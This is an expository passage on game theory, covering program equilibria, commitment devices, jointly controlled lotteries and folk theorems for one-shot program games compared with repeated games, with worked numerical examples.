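The two players' payoffs are equal only if *p* = *q*, in which case each player gets 10*p* − 8*p*². This is largest when 10 − 16*p* = 0, which gives *p* = 5/8 and a payoff of 6 1/4 − 3 1/8 = 3 1/8. With these probabilities, both players fight 25 times in 64 and both relinquish 9 times in 64, so they waste more than half of their attempts.

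Independent play also limits unequal agreements. If player 2 still gets the minimax payoff of 2, player 1 can get as much as 8 with correlated play but at most 4.5 with independent play. Player 1 gets 4.5 when player 1 fights three quarters of the time and player 2 fights half the time.

In a repeated game, the players could take turns relinquishing. To reach (5, 5) in a single round, they need a shared random draw to decide who relinquishes and a punishment for ignoring it. If a coin toss selects player 2 to relinquish and there is no punishment for fighting, player 2 will fight and get 2 instead of 0. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, in which players receive private recommendations from a random device and then choose freely, therefore gives only (2, 2) in this game.

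### Commitment devices

Kalai and colleagues replace programs with commitment devices, which are more abstract. Each player has a set of devices, and a response function assigns a pair of actions in the base game to every pair of devices. A device can represent a program, an agent, a contract or an advertisement. Choosing devices is then an ordinary game with its own Nash equilibria.

A device responds to the other player's device, never to the action that device selects. This rules out the problem of circularity in earlier theories of conditional promises. The two shops that want to undercut each other by $50, for example, can each post a price and promise to charge $50 less than the other's posted price. If both post $500, both sell at $450.

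Another of their examples is a divorce in which the two spouses face a Prisoner's Dilemma and may hire lawyers. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching, for the same reason that two copies of CliqueBot are in equilibrium. But the lawyers only have to recognise each other's type, so their instructions need not be identical.

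The theorem also requires commitment to be voluntary. For each action in the base game, a player must have a neutral device that plays that action whatever device the other player has chosen. The other player's devices may react to a player who declines to commit, but the reaction must not depend on which action that player has picked. For example, a flexible lawyer is aggressive towards a spouse who comes without a lawyer, whether or not that spouse intends to cooperate.

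Because of this privacy, any devices the other player uses produce the same mixed strategy against all of a player's neutral devices. As in Tennenholtz's model, the player can then switch to the best reply to that strategy, so no equilibrium gives a player less than the minimax payoff.

In 1991, Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai proved a partial folk theorem for players who delegate to agents. It covers combinations of definite actions that are better for everyone than some Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The theorem adds nothing in fight-or-relinquish, because no single cell of the table gives both players more than 2.

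### A lottery that neither player can bias

The commitment folk theorem states that every finite two-player game has a voluntary device space whose equilibria produce all the individually rational payoffs of correlated play. The same device space works for all of these payoffs. Building it requires knowing which actions the players can take but not their payoffs, so an organiser who doesn't know what the players want could set it up, as the 2007 draft points out.

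In the proof, the players must make a shared random draw without an outside party. They can do this with what game theorists call a jointly controlled lottery. In its simplest form, two players each write down 1 or 2 and seal it in an envelope. Player 1 gets a disputed item if the numbers match, and player 2 gets it otherwise. If either player picks 1 or 2 with equal probability, a match is as likely as a mismatch, whatever the other player writes.

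Kalai and colleagues extend this from a fair coin to any set of probabilities. In their construction, each device consists of a target, a fall-back action, and a number between 0 and 1.

The target assigns a probability to each cell of the payoff table. A lottery can match these probabilities by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per cell, each as long as that cell's probability. A number drawn uniformly from the interval then lands in each segment with the right probability.

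If both players submit the same target, the devices add the two submitted numbers and keep only the fractional part of the sum. The segment containing the result determines the outcome, and each device plays its owner's part in it. If the targets differ, each device plays its owner's fall-back action. A player who doesn't want to commit submits a blank instead of a target, which also leads to the fall-back actions. These blank submissions are the neutral devices that voluntariness requires.

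For example, suppose the players of fight-or-relinquish agree on payoffs of 7 and 3. Player 1 should fight alone with probability 0.7 and player 2 with probability 0.3, so the segment from 0 to 0.7 is assigned to the first outcome and the rest to the second. If the players submit 0.8 and 0.45, the sum is 1.25 and its fractional part is 0.25, so player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes.

In equilibrium, both players submit the agreed target, draw their numbers uniformly at random, and draw their fall-back actions from the mixed strategy that holds the other player to the minimax payoff. A player could try to change the result in two places.

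A player cannot change the probabilities by choosing the number differently. Suppose that player 2 always submits 0.45, while player 1's number is still uniform. Adding 0.45 to player 1's number, and subtracting 1 if the sum reaches 1, shifts it along the interval. The result is below 0.7 if player 1's number is below 0.25 or at least 0.55, and these two ranges have a total length of 0.7. The total is the same for any other number player 2 might submit, so the probabilities are also the same however player 2 chooses it.

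A player who submits a different target or a blank triggers the fall-back actions. That player then faces the other's minimax strategy and gets at most the minimax payoff, which is no more than the agreement provides. In the example, player 2 would get at most 2 instead of 3. Neither player can gain by deviating, so the devices are in equilibrium, and the outcomes occur with exactly the target probabilities.

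A player's device must not be able to respond to the other player's fall-back action. Kalai and colleagues show why with a variant of the game in which a player can fight in either of two styles. One player wants the styles to match and the other wants them to differ. In a fight, the player who gets the combination they want earns 3 and the other earns 1, so a punisher has to choose between the styles at random to hold the opponent to an average of 2. The devices output definite actions, so the punisher has to make the random choice before submitting a device. If the opponent's device could respond to the chosen style, the opponent would always earn 3. The construction prevents this because no device in the space responds to the other's fall-back action.

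Randomising in advance also explains how devices that output only definite actions can achieve more than programs that output mixed strategies. In the commitment theorem, the players choose their devices at random, and the devices combine the results of those choices. Tennenholtz considered equilibria in which each player submits one particular program, so the programs had no shared random element to combine.

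The lottery works only if at least one player's number is uniform and neither player knows the other's number when choosing. Submitting the numbers simultaneously meets the second condition. If the players have to submit openly, Kalai and colleagues suggest a method from cryptography. A player submits a large number that is the product of two primes for one choice or three primes for the other. Under current assumptions, nobody else can tell which, but the player can later prove it by revealing the factors.

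Biased coins need a more elaborate procedure. Suppose that two devices each produce heads with probability 3/4, and the lottery depends on whether they match. They match with probability 9/16 + 1/16 = 5/8, but a player who always submits heads raises this to 3/4. *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins* (Solan, Solan and Solan, 2018) uses many tosses and gives each pair of results a score. For these two coins, the scores are proportional to −1 for two heads, 3 for one head and one tail, and −9 for two tails. The average score is 0 whatever one player submits, because heads gives ¾ · (−1) + ¼ · 3 = 0 and tails gives ¾ · 3 + ¼ · (−9) = 0.

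The procedure adds up the scores until the sum of their squares reaches a set level. The total then roughly follows a bell curve whose shape neither player can influence, and the procedure divides this curve into segments with the desired probabilities. It always ends after a limited number of tosses, but the resulting probabilities are only approximately right. Solan and colleagues also describe an exact version, which might never end if one player interferes. If it never ends, the record of tosses shows who interfered.

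### Finite sets of devices

Players in the commitment theorem can choose any real number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many devices. Kalai and colleagues prove a version with a finite set. For any whole number *n*, they restrict the targets to probabilities that are multiples of 1/*n*, and each player picks one of the *n* numbers 1/*n*, 2/*n*, and so on up to 1. The equal agreement in fight-or-relinquish needs only *n* = 2. A larger *n* allows closer approximations of other agreements. The time needed to compute the outcome grows slowly, as a polynomial in the number of digits of *n*.

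A finite set of devices almost never gives the exact theorem. For games whose payoffs are rational numbers, Kalai and colleagues show that a single finite voluntary device space can produce every agreement only if the feasible and individually rational payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. This happens, for example, when each player's action affects only the other player's payoff.

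The slanted side in fight-or-relinquish, from (8, 2) to (2, 8), shows why a finite device space cannot reach every payoff profile. Payoffs on this side total 10, the largest total in the table, so every outcome that occurs in an equilibrium with such payoffs must also total 10. The devices that the players use therefore form a smaller game in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, and all equilibria of such a game have the same payoffs. A finite device space contains only finitely many such games, so it reaches only finitely many of the infinitely many points on the side.

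### Programs that pay for their running time

Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist then at Northwestern University, brought correlated play back to ordinary programs. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008), he allows players to submit any program, including those that contain loops or simulate their opponents. To deal with programs that run forever, he reduces a player's payoff the longer their program runs. If the program takes *t* steps, he multiplies the payoff by δ^*t*, where δ is slightly below 1.

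He suggests thinking of δ as about 1 − 10⁻¹². At that value, a program that runs for a million steps loses about a millionth of its payoff. A player whose program never outputs an action gets 0, the worst possible result because all payoffs in his base games are at least 0. If only one program fails to stop, the other player gets the best payoff that their own program's action could have earned, so nobody can harm an opponent by submitting a program that runs forever.

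Players may choose at random which program to submit, but the programs are deterministic. In Fortnow's equilibrium, each player picks a string of *n* random bits and writes it into the program. The program checks whether the opponent's program matches the expected text, apart from the random string. If it does, the program compares the two strings bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. It then looks up the resulting string in a table of outcomes and plays its owner's action in that outcome.

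With one bit each, for example, matching bits could mean that player 1 fights alone, and different bits that player 2 does. If player 1's bit is random, the bits match half the time whichever bit player 2 writes. Player 2 could instead write a program that reads player 1's bit before acting, but that program's text would differ from the expected text.

When the text differs, the program simulates the opponent's program to predict its action, then plays whatever action hurts the opponent most. A deviator might try to avoid punishment by simulating the punishing program in return. If each simulation starts another without end, the deviator's program produces no action and its owner gets 0.

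Under Fortnow's theorem, the players can come within any given margin of the payoffs of an agreement that is individually rational in his sense, if δ is close enough to 1. They cannot match those payoffs exactly because finite strings produce only probabilities that are multiples of 1/2^*n*, and because checking the other program takes a little time, which lowers the players' payoffs even when everyone complies.

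This cost brings back a condition that Tennenholtz's theorem had avoided. Fortnow requires that some outcome give each player strictly more than the worst that the opponent can inflict. His counterexample is this game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **D** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Player 1, who chooses the row, can always get 1 by playing U and can never get more. Suppose the players agree to play (U, L) and (D, R) with equal probability, for payoffs of 1 and 3. Player 1 would do better to submit a short program that plays U immediately, since it earns the same 1 and saves computing time. Player 2 would then gain by playing L and getting 5. Fortnow concludes that no program equilibrium comes close to (1, 3), even though checking reduces payoffs only slightly for any δ below 1.

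Simulating a deviator also produces equilibria in some infinite games that otherwise have none. In Fortnow's largest-integer game, two players each name a whole number. The larger number wins 100, and a tie gives each player 50. The game has no Nash equilibrium, because a player can always do better by naming a larger number. In the program game, each player can submit a program that outputs 1 if the opponent's text is as expected, and otherwise simulates the opponent and outputs a number larger by one. Players who comply get slightly less than 50, and a deviator gets 0.

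### How low Fortnow's payoff floor lies

Fortnow claims to achieve correlated payoffs "down to the pure minimax of each player" and calls this more general than the earlier theorems. The phrase could refer to either of two quantities. In games where randomising helps, one is above the ordinary minimax payoff and the other is below it.

In one reading, the punisher commits to a single action and the victim gives the best reply. The victim's payoff is then the minimum, over the punisher's actions, of the maximum the victim can obtain. This is at least as high as the ordinary minimax payoff, because a punisher who can't randomise has fewer options. In the other reading, the victim commits to a single action and the punisher replies. The victim's payoff is then the maximum, over the victim's actions, of the minimum to which the punisher can reduce it, and this is at most the ordinary minimax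 payoff.

The paper's formulas have the form of the higher value, a minimum of a maximum, but pair the players with the wrong payoff functions. The proof uses the lower value. Its punishing program simulates the deviator's program to find what it will play, then chooses the most damaging reply, so the deviator can secure only what a single, fully predictable action would guarantee. Fortnow says the theorem is stronger than its predecessors, which is true only with this lower value as the floor.

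Matching pennies makes the difference visible. Add 1 to all payoffs so that none is negative: the winner gets 2 and the loser 0.

| What the punisher can do | Victim's payoff |
|---|---|
| Commit to one face, which the victim sees | 2 |
| Toss a coin | 1 |
| See the victim's face and reply | 0 |

The two payoffs always add up to 2, so a floor of 2 for each player would rule out every agreement, and a floor of 1 would allow only the even split. Fortnow's floor is 0, so the players can agree, for instance, that player 1 wins three quarters of the time. Player 2 then gets 0.5, which is below the ordinary minimax payoff of 1, but would lose by submitting any other program, because player 1's program would simulate it.

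The lower floor depends on forbidding random choices inside programs. If player 2's program could pick a face at random after player 1's program had read it, player 2 would win half the time and earn 1. Choosing randomly between two deterministic programs beforehand doesn't help, because player 1's program reads the one that player 2 submits. All these floors coincide in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in fight-or-relinquish, where the best defence is a single action.

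### Punishment by two or more players

When several players punish one, the floor also depends on whether the punishers can coordinate their random choices. Suppose player 1 chooses A or B while players 2 and 3 each choose L or R. Player 1 gets 0 if the choices are (A, L, L) or (B, R, R), and 1 otherwise.

If players 2 and 3 choose L independently with probabilities *a* and *b*, player 1 loses with probability *ab* after playing A and with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) after playing B. The punishers want to make the smaller of these two probabilities as large as possible. The product of the two is *a*(1 − *a*) · *b*(1 − *b*). Both *a*(1 − *a*) and *b*(1 − *b*) are at most 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16 and the smaller probability is at most 1/4. The punishers reach this bound by setting *a* = *b* = 1/2, which holds player 1 to 3/4.

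If the punishers share a coin that player 1 can't see, they can both play L on heads and both play R on tails. Their actions then always match, and player 1 loses half the time with either action. No other joint plan does better, since the probabilities that both play L and that both play R can't add up to more than 1. Correlated punishers thus hold player 1 to 1/2.

Tennenholtz defines the minimax payoff with independent punishers, so his theorem gives player 1 at least 3/4 in this game. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses the same definition even where all programs can read a common random sequence. The sequence helps the players carry out an agreement but doesn't by itself help two of them punish the third. If players 2 and 3 used it to choose between both playing L and both playing R, player 1's program could read the same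 sequence and choose the safe action every time.

Kalai and colleagues use the lower floor when they extend their theorem to more than two players. Their punishers run a jointly controlled lottery among themselves. In the example, players 2 and 3 could each submit a random bit with their devices, and if player 1 deviated, the devices would play two Ls if the bits matched and two Rs if they didn't. Player 1's device must not be able to respond to those bits. The 2007 draft had left open whether all devices should be visible to everyone or whether a group could have devices that only its members' devices could see.

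The disadvantage of punishing independently may be modest in a typical game. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) compares what a team can achieve against a single opponent with and without correlation. In randomly generated three-player games, the ratio of the team's payoff with correlation to its payoff without fell towards about 1.15 as the number of actions grew. In the example here the ratio is 2, since the punishers succeed half the time with correlation and a quarter of the time without it. In one class of games tested, a model of price competition between firms, correlation seemed to become more important as the number of actions grew.

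Punishers don't need a hidden coin if they can read player 1's mixed strategy. Suppose player 1 deviates to a program that plays A with probability *q*. Players 2 and 3 submit programs that read *q* and play L if it is at least 1/2 and R otherwise. Both programs apply the same rule to the same text, so their actions always match. Player 1 then gets the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*, which is at most 1/2. A program that tosses a fair coin gets 1/2 whatever the others do, so the floor is 1/2 and not 3/4.

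The same equality holds in every finite game. If the punishers know the mixed strategy they face, some fixed combination of actions is as damaging as any random plan, and they can choose it without correlating. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) uses this argument to show that a player's maximin value is the same against independent and correlated opponents. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, with the punishers treated as a single opponent, this value equals the player's payoff under correlated punishment.

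This method requires a richer language than Tennenholtz's, one in which the punishers' programs can compute the probabilities another program will use. If they could predict its actual action, as in Fortnow's two-player model, they would both play L against A and both play R against B, and player 1 would get 0. Fortnow left the case of more than two players as an open question.

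## What the one-shot and repeated theorems share and where they part

With correlated play, the folk theorem for open-source games covers the same payoffs as the one for repeated games. Kalai and colleagues give this as one reason for calling their result a folk theorem. Tennenholtz describes programs as a way to apply the ideas behind folk theorems to one-shot games. The proofs of both theorems combine an agreement with a threat to hold any lone deviator to the minimax payoff, but they differ in what makes the threat work.

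| | Repeated game | Program game |
|---|---|---|
| **How a deviation comes to light** | The others see a wrong action after the round | The others' programs find a different text before anyone acts |
| **When the punishment starts** | In the next round | In the same move |
| **Who punishes** | The players, who decide again in every round | The programs, which the players can no longer change |
| **How payoffs average** | Over many rounds | Over the possible results of a random draw |
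| **What the players must know** | Everyone's past actions, and that no round is certain to be the last | The text that each program really runs |

In both games, the players must also expect the same agreement before they start.

### Averages over time and averages over chance

When players of fight-or-relinquish take turns, a player who relinquishes in one round can expect a payoff of 10 in the next. In the one-shot game, a coin toss decides who relinquishes, and the loser gets no later payoff to make up for it. Agreeing to the toss is individually rational only before it happens, so the programs must still bind their owners afterward.

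Random agreements cause a different problem in repeated games, where players see each other's actions but not the probabilities behind them. Suppose player 1 has agreed to cooperate half the time at random and then defects three times in a row. This happens by chance one time in eight, so player 2 can't tell whether player 1 is cheating. A fixed schedule of actions avoids the problem, but some punishments have to be random. Fudenberg and Maskin show that such punishments can still work when players see only actions, if the punishers receive suitable rewards afterwards. Tennenholtz's programs don't need these rewards because the probabilities are part of their text.

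### How much patience an agreement needs

A player who deviates in a repeated game keeps the gain from that round but is punished in later ones. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the players can get average payoffs of 4 for player 1 and 1.5 for player 2 by alternating between a round in which both cooperate and a round in which only player 1 defects. Player 2 then gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. If either player deviates from this schedule, both defect forever.

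To compare streams of payoffs, multiply each discounted sum by 1 − δ, so that a constant payoff of 1 per round is worth 1. At the start of a cooperative round, keeping to the schedule is worth

(1 − δ)(3 + 3δ² + 3δ⁴ + …) = 3/(1 + δ)

to player 2. Defecting earns 5 in that round and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ.

Player 2 therefore keeps to the schedule if 3/(1 + δ) ≥ 5 − 4δ. This rearranges to 4δ² − δ − 2 ≥ 0, which holds when δ is at least (1 + √33)/8, or about 0.84. If δ is the probability of another round, the game must last more than six rounds on average.

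Nothing else in the schedule requires as much patience. In the rounds when player 1 defects, player 2 could gain only 1 by defecting too, and a discount factor of 1/2 is enough to prevent that. Player 1 cooperates in the cooperative rounds at any discount factor above about 0.37. The threshold of 0.84 is slightly higher than the 0.8 needed if the players toss a coin before each round, because under alternation player 2 knows that the next payoff will be 0.

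Alternating also doesn't produce exactly 4 and 1.5, since earlier rounds count for more. At the threshold, players get about 3.91 and 1.63 if they start with a cooperative round, and about 4.09 and 1.37 if they start with the other kind. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cooperative start, the payoffs are about 3.99 and 1.51. They reach 4 and 1.5 only in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

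In the program game, player 2 cannot earn 5 before the punishment, because player 1's program compares the texts before it acts. The discount factor doesn't matter, so even a player who cares nothing about the future will comply.

The difference grows as agreements become more unequal. Suppose the players of the repeated game toss a possibly biased coin before each round to choose between the same two outcomes, and player 2 gets *v* on average. The condition is then δ ≥ 2/(1 + *v*). The threshold is about 0.95 for *v* = 1.1 and about 0.99 for *v* = 1.02. For *v* = 1, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Tennenholtz's program works for all three agreements, with only the stored probabilities changed.

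### Threats that need no later decision

Punishers in a repeated game may prefer not to punish, so the subgame-perfect versions of the theorem need extra conditions. In a program game, the players make no decisions after submitting their programs, so subgame perfection rules out none of the program equilibria.

The one-shot theorem allows some very bad outcomes that subgame perfection rules out in the repeated game. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example, three players each choose one of two actions, and all get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. No subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives them less than 1/4. The proof first shows that, whatever probabilities the players use, one of them can get at least 1/4 in a single round. At least two players must each choose the same action with probability at least 1/2, so the third can choose that action and match both with probability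 at least 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4.

Now let *w* be the lowest average payoff that the subgame-perfect equilibria allow. A player who deviates in the first round can get at least 1/4 immediately. That player also gets at least *w* on average afterwards, because subgame perfection requires the punishment to be an equilibrium too. Deviating must not pay, so

*w* ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δ*w*,

which gives *w* ≥ 1/4.

In the program game, the same players can all get 0 in equilibrium, although each would get 1 if all three matched. Suppose they all submit a copy-matching program for an agreement in which players 1 and 3 choose one action and player 2 chooses the other. If one of them submits a different program, the other two programs choose different actions from each other, so the deviator still gets 0. This punishment doesn't have to be an equilibrium of any later game.

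If a player leaves out a threat that would hurt them to carry out, their program's text no longer matches the others, so the other programs would punish them. For repeated games, Aumann, Shapley and Rubinstein needed a chain of threats against players who fail to punish. A copy-matching program gets the same effect from a single comparison, because its text contains both the agreement and the threat.

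Credibility is less of a problem when the punisher loses nothing by punishing. In Kalai and colleagues' divorce example, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other spouse does, because the lawyer's aggression is also the best response to anyone the lawyer punishes.

### The objection from binding commitment

The theorem for repeated games explains how cooperation can survive without outside enforcement, whereas the theorem for program games assumes that something runs every program as submitted and gives the other programs its true text. A critic can fairly say that this moves the problem of credible threats into the assumptions instead of solving it, and can ask why players who can bind themselves don't simply sign an enforceable agreement to cooperate.

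Philosophers had a similar dispute about David Gauthier's claim that cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be rational for someone who has adopted a disposition to do so. Critics replied that an irrevocable disposition would cause the person to cooperate without making the cooperation rational. Part of this dispute doesn't arise for program equilibrium, because the theorem concerns only the choice of program. It doesn't imply that defecting would be irrational for a player who could still choose an action.

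Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their commitment devices are mathematical constructions and may not be natural in real life. They leave open whether an outside body would have to supply such devices or players could develop them themselves, perhaps along with a vocabulary for describing commitments.

Contracts sometimes provide what the theorem assumes. In another of Kalai and colleagues' examples, a real estate office has many contracts, and a buyer and a seller each choose one to sign. The sale goes through only if they sign the same one. This works like a copy-matching program with no sale as the punishment, and a court can enforce the contract.

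Advertisements can work in a similar way, as when a shop commits itself in print to matching its competitors' posted prices. Such promises can help sellers cooperate at their customers' expense. Kalai and colleagues cite 1986 research on markets with few sellers, which found that these promises can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice, whatever the others do.

Delegated agents are a less certain solution. An agent with an irreversible instruction commits the person who hired them, but if that person can change the instruction, the threat again depends on what they want when it is time to carry it out. The other players also need to know the instruction. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro argued in 1985 that delegation can't really change a game's equilibrium if the other players don't observe it. But Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai argued in 1993 that even unobserved delegation can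 have a large effect on payoffs when only subgame-perfect equilibria count.

The repeated-game theorem also makes a demanding assumption, that the players will probably meet again and care enough about it. Strangers who trade once don't satisfy it, though they may be able to sign a contract. Two neighbouring shops can expect to compete for years but may have no legal way to bind themselves.

### Errors and imperfect observation

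Observation can fail because a deviation goes unnoticed or because a player who complied appears to have deviated. These errors affect the two games differently.

Suppose that there are no false alarms and that a deviation comes to light with probability *d*. Mutual cooperation in the program game, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, then requires *d* to be at least 1/2. In the repeated game, a player who defects once gets 5 in that round, followed by 1 per round if the others notice and 3 per round if they don't. Defecting doesn't pay if

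5(1 − δ) + δ[*d* + 3(1 − *d*)] ≤ 3,

which rearranges to *d* ≥ 1/δ − 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the players need to notice only one defection in nine. Players with a discount factor below 2/3 need more reliable detection than players of the program game do.

False alarms can do more damage in the repeated game than in the one-shot game. If both programs in the one-shot game wrongly find a mismatch 1% of the time, and both defect when they do, each player's expected payoff falls only from 3 to 2.98. In the repeated game, suppose each round has a 1% chance of a false alarm, after which both players defect forever. Each player then gets an average of about 2.83 with a discount factor of 0.9, 2.01 with 0.99, and 1.18 with 0.999. More patient players do worse because they give more weight to the rounds after the first false alarm.

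Players can limit this damage by returning to cooperation after a fixed number of rounds, or by trying to work out who deviated. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which the theorem survives when players see only a public result that depends partly on chance, such as the profits of a partnership. The main condition is that, for some combinations of actions, no deviation by one player changes the probabilities of the results in the same way as a deviation by another. The results then provide evidence about who deviated, so the players can punish that player without punishing everyone.

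In the standard program game, the programs compare texts only once, with no later round to correct a mistake. Under the (4, 1.5) agreement, an accidental extra space in player 2's program lowers player 1's payoff by 3 and player 2's by 0.5.

Derek Parfit describes a more serious mistake in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). Two people on a desert island can read each other's dispositions. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb to enslave the other, and has become disposed to carry out such threats. The other has become disposed to ignore threats, since this is the only way to stay free. In a momentary lapse, the bomb's owner threatens to kill them both unless the other hands over a coconut. If both act on their dispositions, both die. Gauthier once accepted that ignoring the threat would still be rational, but later revised his view. A person in this position might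 still give up the coconut, but a program would run as written.

Reading intentions and observing past actions can also support each other. *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games* (Block and Levine, 2015) describes a game in which each player chooses a code of conduct and receives a noisy signal about whether the other has chosen the same one. The signal could come from a person's expression or manner. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 5 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0.

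A player following the code cooperates unless the signal indicates that the two players' codes differ. It does so with probability *q* when the codes differ and with probability *p* when they are the same. Two players who follow the code get 5 − 4*p* each, and a player who always defects against it gets 6 − 5*q*. Following the code is therefore an equilibrium if *q* ≥ (1 + 4*p*)/5. The required chance of detection is 20% without false alarms and 28% if false alarms occur 10% of the time.

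Repeating the game lowers this requirement, even when the players know which round is the last. Suppose there are *T* rounds, with *T* at least 2, and no false alarms or discounting. The players cooperate until someone defects, but a player whose signal reveals a different code defects from the start. The threat of later punishment deters defection in the earlier rounds, so the best deviation is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. This gains only 1 if the other player doesn't detect the different code, while a detected deviator loses the benefits of cooperation in every round. A detection probability of only 1/(4*T* + 2) is therefore enough to deter the deviation, which is 10% for two rounds and about 2.4% for ten.

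Block and Levine extend this idea to repeated games in which each player privately receives noisy evidence of what the others did. In 1991 Fudenberg and Levine had found approximate equilibria, where a player might gain slightly by deviating, for such games. Block and Levine prove that even a small chance of detecting a different code can turn these into exact equilibria, because a small risk of a mild punishment outweighs that gain. Their theorem generally covers fewer payoffs than the standard one, partly because it relies on punishments that keep every player's payoff low at the same time. It also requires players to be able to pass on information through their actions even if one of them tries to prevent it. In later work, Block and Levine prove a folk theorem for games where only some players receive informative signals about the others' codes. The players can send public messages, and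 in equilibrium they report their private information truthfully.

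## When players have private information, 2012 to 2023

The theorems so far assume that every player knows how much each outcome is worth to everyone else, but bargainers often don't know this. A seller may know about hidden faults in the goods, and a buyer has little reason to tell the seller the highest price they would pay.

Game theorists model situations where players have private information as Bayesian games. Each player has a type, which represents what that player knows and the others don't. The types are random, and all players know the probabilities, but each player sees only their own type. A strategy gives an action for every type the player might have. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no player, whatever their type, can raise their expected payoff by switching to another action.

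### Conditions on an agreement

Suppose a seller owns a machine that is equally likely to be good or poor, and only the seller knows which. Its value depends on its quality:

| | Worth to the seller | Worth to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Good machine** | 8 | 14 |
| **Poor machine** | 2 | 4 |

Either the buyer or the seller can refuse to trade, and then neither gains anything. An agreement is ex post efficient if someone who knew all the types could not make one player better off without making another worse off. Here, an ex post efficient agreement must always lead to trade, since the machine is always worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

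Suppose they agree on a price of 8.5 whatever the quality. The seller gains 0.5 on a good machine and 6.5 on a poor one. The buyer gains 5.5 on a good machine and loses 4.5 on a poor one, for an average gain of 0.5. The agreement is interim individually rational, because each player, knowing only their own type, expects at least as much as they would get if the other refused to trade. It is not ex post individually rational, because a buyer who knew the machine was poor would refuse.

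A price of 11 for a good machine and 3 for a poor one would solve this problem. Each player would gain 3 from trading a good machine and 1 from trading a poor one. But if the buyer must rely on the seller's word, the owner of a poor machine can call it good and gain 9 instead of 1. An agreement is incentive compatible if no type can gain by claiming to be another type. The fixed price of 8.5 meets this condition because it doesn't depend on what the seller claims.

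Incentive compatibility can rule out efficiency. Suppose three machines in four are poor. If the players always trade, the price must be the same for both types, since otherwise every seller would claim to have whichever type sells for more. The owner of a good machine needs at least 8, but the average machine is worth only ¾ · 4 + ¼ · 14 = 6.5 to the buyer. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a similar conflict can arise when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of the goods.

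In games with more possible punishments than refusing to trade, interim individual rationality needs a more careful definition. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, require a punishment plan under which no type of the deviating player can expect more than the agreement provides. The punishers may base their actions on their own types and a common random draw, but they don't know the deviator's type, so a single plan has to work against every type. The deviator also has to respond without knowing the punishers' types. If the deviator learns them, the punishment may be too weak.

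### A choice of device as a message

Commitment devices can help even when players have no reason to deceive each other. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure lies in one of three places with equal probability, and it takes two people to dig it up. Player 1 lives at the first place and player 2 at the second. Each knows whether the treasure is where they live, but they can't talk, and each must pick one place to go without seeing where the other goes.

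Without devices, each player can stay home if the treasure is there and otherwise go to the other player's home. They then meet at the treasure if it is at either home but miss it if it is at the third place, so they succeed two times in three. No plan does better, because a player who doesn't have the treasure at home can't tell the other two places apart and will reach the right one at most half the time.

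Now each player can choose between a stubborn device and a flexible one. The stubborn device sends its owner home. The flexible device sends its owner to the other player's home if the other player's device is stubborn, and to the third place if it is also flexible. Each player picks the stubborn device if the treasure is at their own home and the flexible one otherwise. They then always meet at the treasure, and neither can do better.

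A player's choice of device reveals their private information to the other player's device, because the players choose their devices after learning whether the treasure is at home. Kalai and colleagues point out that players in a model could also commit before receiving their private information, but a choice made that early couldn't convey it.

### Contracts that refer to one another

In *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, Peters and Szentes (2012) study players who write contracts in a formal language, where each contract can depend on the text of the others. A player's contract can therefore convey private information, as the devices do in the treasure hunt, but the other players may use that information against that player.

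A 2009 draft of *Definable and Contractible Contracts* starts with a tax agreement. Pennsylvania exempts residents of another state from its income tax if that state has a reciprocal agreement. A reciprocal law is one that exempts residents of any state with a reciprocal law, so the definition refers to itself and seems to go on forever.

Peters and Szentes write this definition as a finite text. The language includes ordinary arithmetic, and every text in it has a Gödel number. A contract is a function of the other contracts' numbers. One template has a blank, *x*, and reads roughly: "Decode *x* into a text and write the number *x* in that text's blank. Cooperate if the other contract has the same Gödel number as the resulting text, and otherwise defect."

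The template has a Gödel number too. If that number is 500, writing 500 in the blank completes the contract. Carrying out the completed contract involves decoding 500 to get the template and writing 500 in its blank, which reproduces the completed contract. Like CliqueBot, the contract therefore cooperates exactly when the other player has submitted the same contract. With several templates and several blanks, players can write different contracts that each check for the others.

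Each of these contracts specifies one or more permitted actions, and after everyone has seen the contracts, each player picks an action from their own set. A contract that permits every action serves the same purpose as the neutral devices of Kalai and colleagues, so no equilibrium gives anyone less than their minimax payoff. When nobody has private information, these contracts give a folk theorem. In the theorem's basic form, players don't randomise, so the minimax payoff is the one that punishers can impose with definite actions. Peters and Szentes add that if players randomise over contracts, the lottery of Kalai and colleagues extends the theorem to correlated play with rational probabilities.

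Peters and Szentes's language also includes contracts that no computer could evaluate. For example, a contract can cooperate with every contract that defines the same function as a given one, however it is worded, and no program can test for this in general. Peters and Szentes count the inclusion of such contracts as an advantage over programs. Their language also avoids the halting problem, because each contract specifies a definite set of actions even if no one can work out what they are. A court would still have to work them out to enforce the contract. This difficulty doesn't arise for the contracts in their equilibria, because a computer can evaluate them.

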